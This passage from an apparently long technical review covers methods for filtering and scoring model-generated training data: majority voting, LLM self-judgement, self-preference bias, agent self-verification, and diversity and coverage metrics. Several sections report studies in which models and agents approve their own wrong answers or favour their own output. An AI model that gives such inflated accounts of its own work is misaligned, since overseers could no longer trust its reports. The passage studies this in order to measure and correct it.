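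| 5 | nearly 100% | 16% | 83% |
| 25 | nearly 100% | 1% | 80% |

Accuracy rises at first as samples are added, because a few are enough to outvote scattered mistakes. It then falls because the right answer to a misleading question can win a vote of five by luck, but rarely a vote of 25.

Vote share partly separates right labels from wrong ones here. With 25 samples, labels with at least 20 votes would be right about 98% of the time, and the rest only about 14% of the time. But this gap exists because the example gives the model's false beliefs lower probability than its true ones. In the clinic question, the generator gives the wrong answer, "7", a probability of 0.90, so "7" would get 22 or 23 votes out of 25, as many as the right answer to a familiar question. No threshold on vote share can separate these two labels, and a student trained on both would get no signal that one is wrong.

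Real models do repeat their mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open-weight models on questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows or which side a finding is on. For 1,503 wrong answers, the same model answered the question again without seeing its earlier answer. Only 8.3% of the new answers were correct, while 75.7% repeated the original error or were compatible with it, and 16.0% were different mistakes or unclear.

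Jin and colleagues also tested accepting an answer when the two attempts agreed. This test accepted 83% to 95% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, was 50% to 55%, where guessing gives 50%. Results may be better for larger models on easier questions. How often a model gives the same answer twice also depends on how random the sampling is.

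Developers can also take a vote among different models, whose mistakes should overlap less. The accuracy of such a vote depends a lot on the task. Jin and colleagues had three language models sort 5,338 medical questions into seven types. At least two of the three agreed on 91.4% of the questions, and a trained annotator who checked 25 of the resulting labels agreed with 24. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had three language models vote on which of two responses to a request was more helpful. The vote matched human annotators on 74 of 100 requests. People disagree with one another about helpfulness, so some of the other 26 may not be model errors.

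Different models may still go wrong on the same items. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked five judge models from different companies whether computer programs would pass particular tests, and compared their verdicts with the real test results. On tests that every program had failed, the judges' verdicts agreed more than chance would produce, at 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Since the correct verdict on these tests was always "fail", the judges must have tended to pass the same failures, and a majority vote would not correct an error that most of them made.

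### Asking the model for a verdict

In self-judgement, the generator or a closely related model reads an example and grades it. It may give a yes-or-no verdict, a numerical rating, a choice between two answers, or a verdict on each item of a checklist. The argument for this is that checking an answer can be easier than finding one. For example, solving an equation may take several steps, but anyone can check a proposed solution by substituting it into the equation. For the clinic question, the generator could check its answer of seven days by listing the dates from 3 to 10 March and counting them, whereas subtracting the dates again would only repeat the original calculation.

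Whether a judge improves a dataset depends on two acceptance rates. Let t be the share of right answers that it accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If a proportion a of the answers is right before filtering, then

odds that an accepted answer is right = a/(1 − a) × t/f

Filtering with a judge raises accuracy only if the judge accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, and a judge that accepts nearly everything changes very little. Jin and colleagues found that their six models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers on average. On a set of pathology images, the models accepted 73.8% of the wrong answers and 80.7% of the right ones. At those rates, filtering would raise a dataset's accuracy from 40% to only about 42%.

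A high acceptance rate doesn't show that a model has special difficulty with its own mistakes, because some judges are lenient with every model's answers. To separate the two, Jin and colleagues collected the wrong answers of all six models and had each model judge every one, using the same prompt and without revealing which model had written the answer. This produced 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers. Every acceptance was a mistake, so they could compare how often each model accepted its own errors with how often it accepted the other models' errors.

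Raw acceptance rates would still be misleading, because some models' errors are more plausible than others'. Jin and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic regression, in outline:

log odds of acceptance = leniency of the judge + plausibility of the generator's errors + dataset + δ × (1 if the judge wrote the answer, otherwise 0)

The baseline also varies from question to question. Each judge has its own δ, and exp(δ) is the adjusted odds ratio. A ratio of 1 would mean that a model treats its own errors the same as others' errors. All six ratios were well above 1, ranging from 2.32 for Lingshu-7B (95% confidence interval 2.06 to 2.62) to 8.53 for MedGemma-1.5-4B.

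An odds ratio of 8.53 means that the odds of a model accepting its own errors are 8.53 times the odds of it accepting other models' errors, not that it accepts its own 8.53 times as often. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of other models' errors on some type of question, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. With an odds ratio of 2.32, it would accept about 78% of its own errors, and with a ratio of 8.53, about 93%.

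A model may be lenient towards its own errors because it fails to detect them or because it favours its own answers, right or wrong. Jin and colleagues ran a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On average, the extra acceptance that a model gave its own work was 7.1 percentage points larger when the answer was wrong (confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0), but this difference varied widely between models. For Gemma-4-E4B, the advantage was 36 points on wrong answers and 10 on right ones. For MedGemma, which had the highest odds ratio, it was 13 points on wrong answers and 14 on right ones, so its leniency towards its own errors may just reflect a general preference for its own answers. The study does not identify the cause, which could be a shared blind spot or a recognisable style.

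Repeating the judgement did not correct most of the errors. After the models received their own verdicts as feedback over five rounds, between 67% and 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong but accepted. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

Jin and colleagues got better results by asking the model narrower questions. In their procedure, MirageCheck, the model first produces a rival answer and then states what feature of the image would decide between the two. A fresh copy of the model looks for that feature without seeing either answer, and the procedure withdraws approval of the original answer unless the observation supports it. MirageCheck accepted 39.5% of wrong answers, compared with 58.9% for the best existing method they tried. Balanced accuracy rose only from 57.8% to 61.2%, because the procedure also rejected more right answers.

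Models may have trouble using evidence as well as finding it, even when the evidence is decisive. In another test, models judged claims about whether a marked region was left or right of the centre of an image, or above or below it. Telling them the coordinate that settled the question raised the share of correct verdicts from 48% to only 57%. An accurate but irrelevant coordinate did not help.

### When the model can run a check

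Software agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on a computer, can check their work by compiling a program, testing it and looking at the files it produces, as well as by rereading their answers. Luo, Wei and colleagues studied how much such checks help in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026). They ran ten agents three times each on 89 tasks and used three language models to identify when an agent first had a complete solution and what its later checks concluded. They then recreated the computer's state at that moment and ran the task's official test on it.

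The agents almost always checked their work, and when they found an error they were right 92.65% of the time. But they detected only 61.43% of the wrong solutions. Of the solutions they checked and found no error in, only 51.52% were correct, though this was still higher than the 31.93% of all first solutions that were correct.

| Agent | First solutions correct | Wrong solutions detected | "No error" verdicts that were right |
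|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 29.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% |
| Opus-4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 67.3% |
| Average of ten agents | 31.9% | 61.4% | 51.5% |

Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest of these agents, caught a larger share of its errors than GPT-5.5 did, but the solutions it approved were much less likely to be correct. It produced so many wrong solutions that the 30% it missed outnumbered the correct ones. GPT-5.5 made fewer errors, and they may have been harder to detect. To judge a filter, a developer therefore needs to know how accurate the data were beforehand as well as what share of the errors the filter catches.

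These checks were only partly self-judgement, because a compiler's output does not depend on what the agent believes. In one example, proof software rejected an agent's proof that addition gives the same result in either order, and the agent corrected it. But the agents chose what to test, so an agent that misread a requirement could repeat the mistake in its test, as with GPT-4o's Verilog programs. Luo and colleagues used language models to classify the conclusion of each check, and compared those classifications with human-corrected ones for only 20 runs, so reporting the percentages to decimal places overstates their certainty.

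### Separating favouritism from quality

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output more highly than it deserves. It is easy to mismeasure because a judge that prefers its own answers to a rival's 60% of the time may be biased, or its answers may really be better.

Chen and colleagues write the probability that a judge prefers its own answer as σ(δ + b), where δ is the true difference in quality, b is the bias, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A preference rate of 60% fits a quality difference of 0.41 with no bias, and it fits a bias of 0.41 with no difference in quality equally well. Separating the two requires an estimate of σ(δ) from somewhere else, which they call a gold judgement. Their measure of bias is

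bias score = (judge's win rate for its own answers) − (win rate under the gold judgement)

In one comparison with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct seems to have slightly underrated its own answers. It gave them a win rate of 52.3%, while the gold judgement was 54.5%. The Llama model, judging the same pairs, gave the Qwen answers 50.0%, so the two models' judgements alone would have suggested that Qwen slightly favoured itself. Small models, by contrast, showed a large bias towards their own answers even when measured against the gold judgement. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct rated its own answers 41.7 points above the gold judgement, compared with 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version.

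The gold judgement in this study is the three-model vote that agreed with people on 74 of 100 requests. It gave an overall win rate of 66%, close to the human figure of 63%, because disagreements in the two directions largely cancelled out. That is accurate enough to establish a bias of 41.7 points, but not the 2.2 points by which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct seemed to underrate itself. A vote of other language models is also not a fully external standard by the definition used here, since those models may share the judge's preferences.

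Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used human preferences as the standard instead. They took conversations in which people had compared answers from two models and asked one of those models to judge the same pair. Their measure is the difference between two rates of agreement with people:

bias = P(judge prefers its own answer, given that people do) − P(judge prefers the other answer, given that people do)

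When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 cases, or 94.5%. When people preferred the other answer, it agreed in only 118 of 278 cases, or 42.5%. The difference of 0.52 was the largest among the eight models tested. However, people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of the pairs, so a judge that chose the kind of answer that usually wins whenever it was unsure would also show a large difference. The 0.52 may therefore overstate GPT-4's favouritism towards its own answers.

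### Why judges favour their own output

Wataoka and colleagues proposed that judges favor familiar text. For six open-weight models, they calculated the difference in perplexity between the two answers in each pair and compared how often the judge and the human raters preferred the first answer at different values of that difference. Most of the models preferred the answer with lower perplexity, and in four of the six this tendency was clearly stronger than in people. For most models, whether the judge had written one of the answers made little difference. A model's own text usually has low perplexity under that model, so a preference for predictable text would look like self-preference.

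If this explanation is right, a model's judgement repeats much of the information in the loss score from the previous section, and a filter that combined the two would count the same preference twice. But Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the model with the strongest bias, and most of the open-weight models they tested are old and weak by present standards.

Pombal and colleagues tested the explanation on newer models and on criteria that a program can check. One benchmark asks for text that follows instructions such as "no commas", and another asks for code that passes a set of tests. They counted how often a judge wrongly marked a failed item as passed, and divided its rate for its own output by its average rate for unrelated models:

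ratio = (share of its own failures that a judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

Most judges had a ratio above 1 on the coding benchmark. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, about 20, because it passed 38.0% of its own failed tests and 1.9% of those from unrelated models. Qwen3-235B had a ratio of 0.83, so it judged its own output somewhat more strictly. On the instructions benchmark, most ratios were only slightly above 1, and few were statistically distinguishable from 1.

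The bugs a strong programmer leaves behind are often subtle, so GPT-5 could look biased only because its failures are hard to spot. Pombal and colleagues checked this by looking only at tests that GPT-5 and one other strong model had both failed. GPT-5 still passed its own failures 5 to 12 times as often as the other model's, depending on which model it was compared with. The difficulty of spotting the bugs probably explains part of the original ratio, but not all of it.

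To test the role of perplexity, they sorted the outputs given to each of nine open-weight judges into quarters by perplexity and recalculated the ratio within each quarter. In the lowest-perplexity quarter, self-preference remained on the coding benchmark, with a ratio of 1.48. The ratio was 1.03 on a benchmark of medical conversations and 0.94 on the instructions benchmark, where the interval included 1. The higher quarters provide little evidence, because they rarely contained a judge's own output.

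These results suggest that perplexity is not the whole explanation, but it may still be part of it. Each quarter covers a wide range, so a judge's own text may still be more predictable than other models' text within the same quarter. This test also had to leave out GPT-5, the judge with the largest bias, for the same reason that the earlier study left out GPT-4.

Whether a judge recognised its own work made a clearer difference. The judges were asked to guess which programs they had written, and the ratio was 1.88 for those they correctly identified and 0.72 for those they did not. Judges may recognise their own work partly by its style. When Chen and colleagues had a separate model rewrite all the answers in one style, the bias of the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points. But rewriting also changes perplexity, so this experiment can't separate the effect of recognition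 from that of familiarity.

A panel of judges reduces the problem but does not remove it. A majority vote of five judges cut the ratio for GPT-5's programs from about 20 to 4.2. A more serious risk for a dataset is that a judge may pass an error because it would make the same error itself, and removing the author's style would not prevent that.

### Planted errors and natural ones

The best evidence for self-judgement comes from Simula, a Google system that plans the range of topics a synthetic dataset should cover, writes the examples and filters them with a critic. In *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation*, Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash for all of these steps. For questions with a definite answer, they asked the critic separately whether the answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, to counter a model's tendency to agree with whatever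 the prompt suggests.

They first tested the critic on planted errors. They took problems with known answers from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and had the model subtly change each answer. Running the critic on the original and altered answers gave the two acceptance rates, t and f. They combined these with the model's actual accuracy on MATH to calculate how accurate its answers should be after filtering. Then they had the model solve the problems, filtered its answers with the critic, and measured the accuracy of those that remained.

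The critic raised accuracy in both tests, but by less on the model's own answers. On harder problems, it had to reject more answers to improve accuracy. The gap between the tests may arise partly because a planted error contradicts the answer the model would give, while a natural error does not. If someone changes the answer to the clinic question to "nine", a generator that always subtracts the dates will get "seven" and detect the mismatch. It will probably approve its own "seven" and reject the correct "eight". A planted-error test is a useful check that a critic works at all, but it tends to overestimate how many natural errors the critic will find.

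Davidson and colleagues also report results for multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. For the English questions, they were as follows:

| Level | Accepted answers that were right | Rejected answers that were right | Number rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 98% | 93% | 14 of 378 |
| High school | 94% | 52% | 46 of 624 |
| College | 89% | 67% | 24 of 302 |

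At every level, the accepted answers were more accurate than the rejected ones. But the critic rejected so few that accuracy on the high-school questions rose only from about 91% to 94%. These figures imply that it rejected about 22 of the 57 wrong answers at that level and about 8 of 38 at college level. It also rejected more right answers than wrong ones at all three levels.

A model can also grade its own data by difficulty. In Simula, the model scores questions relative to one another in small batches, and each question appears in several batches. The system treats the scores as results of pairwise contests and converts them into Elo ratings, as used in chess. On MATH, these ratings rose with human-assigned difficulty levels. For the multiple-choice questions, scores from batches of five also matched school levels better than scores given one question at a time.

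The ratings were worse at predicting where the model itself would fail. If we pick one English question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the one it got wrong has the higher difficulty rating about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For Nepali questions, the figure is 57%. So a model's ratings can match what people find difficult fairly well and still be a weak guide to which of its own answers are wrong.

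Davidson and colleagues then trained a small student, Gemma 3 4B, on data generated for five benchmarks. Adding the critic did not reduce the student's accuracy on any of them, and it clearly helped on the multiple-choice questions, although the critic had rejected only 3% of the data. More complex examples also helped where the generator was strong. On grade-school mathematics, where the generator scored 88%, a student trained on 64,000 of the more complex examples was 10 percentage points more accurate than one trained on as many simpler ones.

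The results were different on LEXam, a set of law examination questions on which the generator scored only 57%. The critic rejected 61% of the items. If the generator was right equally often on the questions it wrote for itself, 57 of every 100 items were correct but only 39 were kept, so the critic rejected at least 18 correct items. It may have rejected some of these for other reasons, such as not following the instructions. After this filtering, only the low-complexity data improved the student as the dataset grew.

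Davidson and colleagues suggest that the generator made more mistakes on complex legal questions, so the complex examples taught the student wrong answers. They did not have lawyers check the data, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is correct, many wrong answers passed the critic, because all the examples in this comparison came from the filtered data.

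## What can a diversity score not see?

A loss score, a vote or a judge's verdict rates one example at a time, so a filter built on any of them can accept thousands of near-copies of the same question. Model-written data are prone to this. Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, compared 1,000 web documents with 1,000 that a model had rephrased. The rephrased ones varied less in wording, in information density and in how much each would help a student. They also built groups of synthetic examples with about the same average usefulness when rated individually, drawing some groups from a single topic cluster and others from as many as 20. When they trained on whole groups and measured the change in loss on separate reference examples, the groups differed far more than their average individual ratings did.

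Developers also score the training set as a whole for diversity. Most diversity scores need only the examples and a rule for how similar two of them are. This makes the scores easy to apply, but they don't check whether the examples are true or compare them with cases outside the set.

### Average distance between embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The most common diversity score averages the distance over all pairs of items:

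average distance = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ_{i<j} (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ))

Here n is the number of items and eᵢ is the embedding of item i. Davidson and colleagues, who built Simula, compute this over the whole dataset and again among each item's ten nearest neighbours, because a dataset can cover many topics and still contain near-copies within each one.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, point out that the average distance between items becomes less sensitive as diversity grows. If a large set consists of m equal groups, with identical items inside each group and unrelated items across groups, the average distance is about 1 − 1/m. Going from two groups to four raises it from 0.5 to 0.75, but going from 20 to 40 raises it only from 0.95 to 0.975.

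In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures on sets of 10,000 items whose diversity ranking they had set in advance. They varied the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread across them, and how different the categories were. Average distance did fairly well on artificial vectors, but its correlation with the true ranking was only about half as strong on sentences from Wikipedia. Su and colleagues advise against using it.

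The results also depended on the embedding model. With one model, average distance was weak at detecting both the number of categories and their evenness. With a second it was reasonable at both, and with a third it was good only at detecting evenness. An embedding model built to represent writing style could not order the sets by topic. A model built to represent topics would probably give the clinic answers "seven days" and "eight days" nearly the same vector, so the score would hardly depend on which answer the data contained.

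### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng designed the Vendi score to count the effective number of different items in a set. It starts from a matrix K that holds the similarity of every pair of items, with 1s on the diagonal. Dividing K by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ are never negative and add up to 1. Each eigenvalue is the share of the set that lies along one independent direction. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

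Vendi = exp( −Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ )

Terms with an eigenvalue of zero count as zero. With four items and invented similarities, the calculation gives these results:

| Four items | Similarity | Eigenvalues of K/4 | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of one question | 1 for every pair | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Two unrelated questions, each copied once | 1 within pairs, 0 across | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2 |
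| Two unrelated questions, each paraphrased once | 0.9 within pairs, 0 across | 0.475, 0.475, 0.025, 0.025 | 2.44 |
| Day counts in four different settings | 0.2 for every pair | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 3.79 |
| Four unrelated questions | 0 for every pair | 0.25 each | 4 |

Suppose the day counts in the fourth row are about a clinic, a ferry service, an exhibition and a library loan, and the generator has subtracted the dates in all of them, so every answer is one day too low. The set still scores 3.79 out of 4. Correcting the answers would change a word or two in each item and probably barely change the score.

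A hundred questions with wrong answers would get a Vendi score of about 63 if every pair had a similarity of 0.2. A hundred items made up of 20 unrelated questions with correct answers, each repeated five times, would score only 20. Friedman and Dieng recommend using the Vendi score alongside a measure of quality, which would help if that measure could detect the errors. If the quality measure is the generator's own loss or its own judgment of the answers, the hundred wrong answers may pass both checks.

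On the Wikipedia test, the Vendi score had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true order. Graph Entropy, which treats the items as a network, did best, at 0.88. Both measures compare only the items in the set, so neither can show that a kind of question is missing because the generator never writes it.

Even adding the missing kind barely changes the Vendi score if there are few examples of it. Suppose the ten thousand day-count questions without a leap year, from the first section, have a Vendi score of 50. Adding one leap-year question would raise the score to about 50.03, and adding a hundred copies of it would raise it to about 50.8, by a rule that Friedman and Dieng prove for combining unrelated sets. The real increase would be smaller, because a leap-year question is partly related to the others. Someone who wants to know whether the data include leap years has to look for them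 specifically. *SynAE* (2026), a framework for assessing synthetic test data for software agents, offers a second measure for this, in which the user names the attributes that should vary.

Comparing synthetic data with real data can reveal missing variety. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) reports that real photographs consistently had substantially higher Vendi scores than images from leading generators. The paper also proves that the expected logarithm of the score rises with the number of items, even if all the items come from the same source. If a developer compares 20,000 synthetic examples with 2,000 real ones, the synthetic set may therefore score higher only because it is larger.

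Even between datasets of equal size, comparing diversity scores doesn't show which cases are missing. In synthetic tables, the missing cases tend to be rare values and unusual combinations, according to Zhang and colleagues, and these contribute least to a Vendi score. Of the seven table-generating methods they audited, only one explicitly measured diversity, and only in part.

### Diversity in a model's gradients

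Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, replaced embeddings with gradients. Two examples with similar gradients push a model's parameters in similar directions, so training on them would teach it similar things. For a question x with answer y, they compute

g(x, y) = −∇_θ log p(y | x; θ) / ‖∇_θ log p(y | x; θ)‖

where θ stands for the parameters of a small proxy model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Dividing by the length of the gradient keeps only its direction. They compress each gradient to 1,024 numbers with a random projection that roughly preserves angles, and then compute the Vendi score with gᵢ · gⱼ as the similarity of examples i and j. They call the result G-Vendi.

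G-Vendi depends on labels more directly than a topic embedding does, because the answer affects the gradient, but it does not score labels higher for being correct. Suppose the proxy assigns equal probability to the answers 6, 7, 8 and 9 to the clinic question and zero to all others. Four copies of the question with the right answer, 8, have identical gradients and a score of 1. If we consider only the gradient with respect to the proxy's output scores, four copies with the answers 6, 7, 8 and 9 have a score of 3, because the three wrong answers add different gradients.

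Four copies that all gave the answer 7 would score 1, so exact repetition of an error keeps the score low. But in long solutions to varied problems, most of the gradient comes from tokens outside the error, so the set could have a high G-Vendi even if every solution contained the same false step.

G-Vendi also measures diversity relative to one model, the proxy. If the proxy handles a leap-year question just like an ordinary day count, the two may have similar gradients, although another model would learn something different from each. Because every gradient has the same length, an example the proxy has already mastered counts as much as one that would change it a lot. In *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation*, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) object more generally that gradient-diversity scores reduce an example's complex effects on a model to a single number.

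Despite these limits, G-Vendi has strong evidence behind it. Jung and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write 1.5 million mathematics problems with solutions, and as many examples of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They drew 300 datasets of varying diversity from these pools and trained a student on each. They then tested the students on benchmarks unlike the seed examples from which the generator had worked, seven for each task, and compared each student's accuracy with that of a student trained on the whole pool. For datasets of the same size, the rank correlations between each score and student performance were as follows:

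| Score | Mathematics | Language inference |
|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.899 | 0.893 |
| Vendi score on embeddings | 0.754 | 0.841 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.751 | 0.806 |
| Average perplexity | −0.631 | 0.597 |

Perplexity predicted worse results on one task and better results on the other, so it would be a poor guide for a new task. Student models trained on 10,000 diverse mathematics problems often did better on the unfamiliar benchmarks than those trained on 100,000 less diverse ones. On test questions similar to the seed examples, dataset size mattered more and the correlation with G-Vendi was weaker.

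In another experiment, the two Vendi scores ranked a pair of datasets in opposite orders. Jung and colleagues generated one set of problems from 10,000 seed problems and 100 personas, which are short descriptions of people that steer the subject matter, and another from 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas. The first set had more kinds of reasoning but fewer topics. Students trained on samples of 10,000 problems from the first set reached 54.8% of the reference student's performance, compared with 38.2% for the second. G-Vendi was higher for the first set (63.2 versus 51.9), while the embedding score was higher for the second (24.5 versus 22.0).

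The original proxy belongs to the same model family as the generator, which makes G-Vendi a self-derived score in this experiment. Jung and colleagues also tried Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the proxy, which provides a useful check. The two proxies ranked the datasets of 10,000 examples similarly, with a correlation of 0.899, and the Llama version predicted student performance slightly better, at 0.909 against 0.898. This small advantage may arise because the Llama proxy and the student share a base model. A Qwen proxy without instruction tuning reached only 0.772, so the choice of proxy matters somewhat.

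A more important limit is that Jung and colleagues controlled for quality by drawing all the datasets for a task from a single pool. None of the datasets could therefore contain a type of problem that the generator never wrote, and their error rates were probably similar. The correlation of 0.9 is good evidence that G-Vendi can rank samples from one pool, but it doesn't show how well G-Vendi would rank datasets from different generators or with very different numbers of systematic errors.

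A diversity score's predictions may be weaker when quality also varies. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) tested 112 ways of adjusting OLMo-7B's internal activity to make it write text with traits such as sycophancy, then used the text to train detectors of those traits. Adding a measure of varied wording to a score for success and coherence helped it predict detector performance more consistently, but the correlations never exceeded 0.49. The study did not use G-Vendi, so the gap between 0.49 and 0.9 may partly reflect a cruder measure of diversity.

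Jung and colleagues also used gradients to generate data. They grouped existing examples by gradient, generated new ones, and kept only those that fell in sparsely filled groups. Student models trained on this data kept improving as the dataset grew beyond 100,000 examples, while data from two simpler generation methods stopped helping between 50,000 and 100,000. *Spokes* (2026) has since used G-Vendi to select pretraining data, the large body of text from which a language model first learns.

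### Coverage on a topic tree

Simula starts with a list of the cases that a dataset should contain. Its generator names the factors that should vary. For stories about cats, these might be the type of cat, the story format and the intended audience. The generator then divides each factor into a tree of increasingly specific topics. At every branch, it makes several sets of proposals, and in a separate call it adds, removes or merges topics. Simula generates examples by choosing combinations of topics from these trees.

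The same trees provide a measure of coverage. A model assigns each example to the topic that fits it best, and at each level of the tree

coverage = (topics with at least one example) / (all topics at that level)

Unlike a Vendi score, a topic tree can show that a topic has no examples, but only if the tree includes that topic. Davidson and colleagues therefore compared generated trees with expert-made trees in six subjects. They define completeness as the share of valid topics in the expert tree that also appear in the generated one.

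| Subject | Simula's completeness | Completeness from a single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical elements | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Risks of language models | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Minerals | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Harmful online content | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Logical fallacies | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Classes of animals | 0.46 | 0.35 |

Simula covered an average of 74% of the experts' topics in the three scientific classifications and 78% in the three more subjective ones, compared with 52% and 50% for a single prompt. Simula did clearly better, but it still missed about a quarter of the experts' topics on average and more than half of the animal classes. The mineral tree also had many unneeded topics, as only 34% were relevant and not duplicates.

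A model from the same family as the generator decided which topics matched and which were valid. This limitation, which Davidson and colleagues acknowledge, could have made the generated trees look better than they are. All six expert trees are also published, so the generator may have learned some of them in training. It could do worse on private or little-documented subjects, where developers most need synthetic data.

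Davidson and colleagues then measured coverage on 1,000 examples from each real and synthetic dataset. The real data almost always covered less of the tree than Simula's data. They conclude that the real data miss large parts of the subject, "assuming our taxonomies describe comprehensive coverage of the target domain". The comparison with experts gives reason to doubt that assumption.

Topics missing from the tree can change which dataset appears to cover more. Suppose a subject has 100 topics that matter and the tree contains 75 of them. A synthetic dataset covers only 70 topics, all in the tree. A real dataset covers 50 topics in the tree and 24 of the 25 that the tree lacks. Measured on the tree, the synthetic dataset covers 93% of the topics and the real dataset 67%. Measured on the whole subject, the synthetic dataset covers 70% and the real dataset 74%.

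The comparison also favours the synthetic data because Simula generated them from topics in the tree. This kind of overlap between what goes into the data and what goes into the score is called coupling, and it inflates the result. The assignment step also wouldn't reveal topics missing from the tree, since a real example on a missing topic goes to the nearest existing one. When Davidson and colleagues measured diversity by embedding distance instead, the real data were more diverse than the synthetic data in some cases and less in others.

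The trees are still useful for planning. Student models generally learned more from data that combined topics from deep in the tree with varied treatments of each topic than from data that used only its top level. Unlike a claim that real data miss part of a subject, this evidence about how to generate data doesn't require the tree to be complete.

### Comparing the data with a reference set

Another way to detect missing cases is to compare synthetic data with a reference set that contains them. Researchers first developed such measures for image generators. They usually come in pairs, with one measuring fidelity (how closely synthetic items resemble real ones) and the other measuring diversity (how much of the real distribution they cover). Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) found in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* that earlier pairs could fail to score two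 identical distributions as a match, and proposed replacements.

The replacements have problems too. *Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) tested six pairs of measures with more than a dozen simple checks, and every measure failed many of them. One check removed nine of the ten clusters in the real data to see whether the diversity score fell as it should.

Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, introduced a new pair for text datasets. Both measures start from distances between embeddings:

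fidelity = exp(−N/κ)

diversity = exp(−(W − N)/κ)

N is the average distance from a synthetic item to the nearest reference item. W is the average distance under the best complete matching of the two sets, in which every reference item must receive its share of synthetic ones. κ is the average distance between two randomly chosen reference items and is used as the unit of distance. If the synthetic items are all close to a few reference items, N is small but W is large, so fidelity is high and diversity is low.

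Suppose 90% of a reference set consists of ordinary day counts and 10% of leap-year questions, with a distance of 1 between the two kinds and 0 within each. Then κ is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and three synthetic datasets would score as follows:

| Synthetic data | Fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 90% ordinary, 10% leap-year | 1 | 1 |
| 100% ordinary | 1 | 0.57 |
| 50% ordinary, 50% leap-year | 1 | 0.11 |

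With a reference set, the missing leap years lower the score, as the second row shows. But the third dataset scores lower still, even though it covers both kinds of question. The score is higher when a dataset matches the proportions in the reference set, so a developer who deliberately generated extra examples of a rare and difficult case would get a lower score.

Wang and colleagues first tested the measures on text that people had sorted by topic. As they added topics to a dataset, its diversity score rose in all ten collections, while fidelity mostly stayed level. They then built seven synthetic versions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, by having GPT-4.1 rewrite between 0.1% and 10% of the original problems many times. After training a small Llama model on each version, they found a correlation of 0.973 between the diversity score and accuracy on the real test questions.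 Fidelity had no statistically significant relationship with accuracy.

The result is encouraging, but it covers only seven datasets. They were designed to differ in how many original problems they drew on, so simply counting those problems would also have ranked them correctly. G-Vendi has passed a harder test, with hundreds of datasets.

The reference set in the GSM8K experiment was also synthetic. Wang and colleagues found the original problems unsuitable because human and model-written text differ in style, and the measures would have mixed differences in style with differences in the mathematics. They had the models rewrite each original problem once and used the rewrites as the reference. This isolates the structure of the problems, and the reference still covers a range of problems that the generator did not choose, because people wrote the originals. But it provides no independent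 check on the solutions, since models wrote them for both sets. If a model makes the same mistake in both, the sets become more alike.

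## When do a model's labelling errors cancel in training, and when do they build up?

Self-derived scores let some wrong labels through, so a student model trained on the filtered data still learns from mistakes. Unrelated mistakes may largely cancel out, but the same mistake repeated in a thousand counts of days would reinforce itself and do more harm. When a model trains on its own output for many rounds, errors can also build up from round to round, causing a decline that researchers call model collapse.

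### What a closed loop can learn

A model that learns only from its own output cannot gain information about anything else. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, derive this from mutual information, written I(X; Z), which measures how much knowing Z reduces our uncertainty about X. They use these symbols:

- X is what the model should learn, such as the rule that makes a day count correct.
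- Zₜ is the state of the model, meaning its parameters, at the start of round t.
- Dₜ is the synthetic data that the model produces in that round.
- Zₜ₊₁ is the model after training on those data.

If generation, scoring and training use nothing except the current model and random numbers, these form a chain, X → Zₜ → Dₜ → Zₜ₊₁, in which each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it. We can split the information that the old and new models jointly hold about X in two ways:

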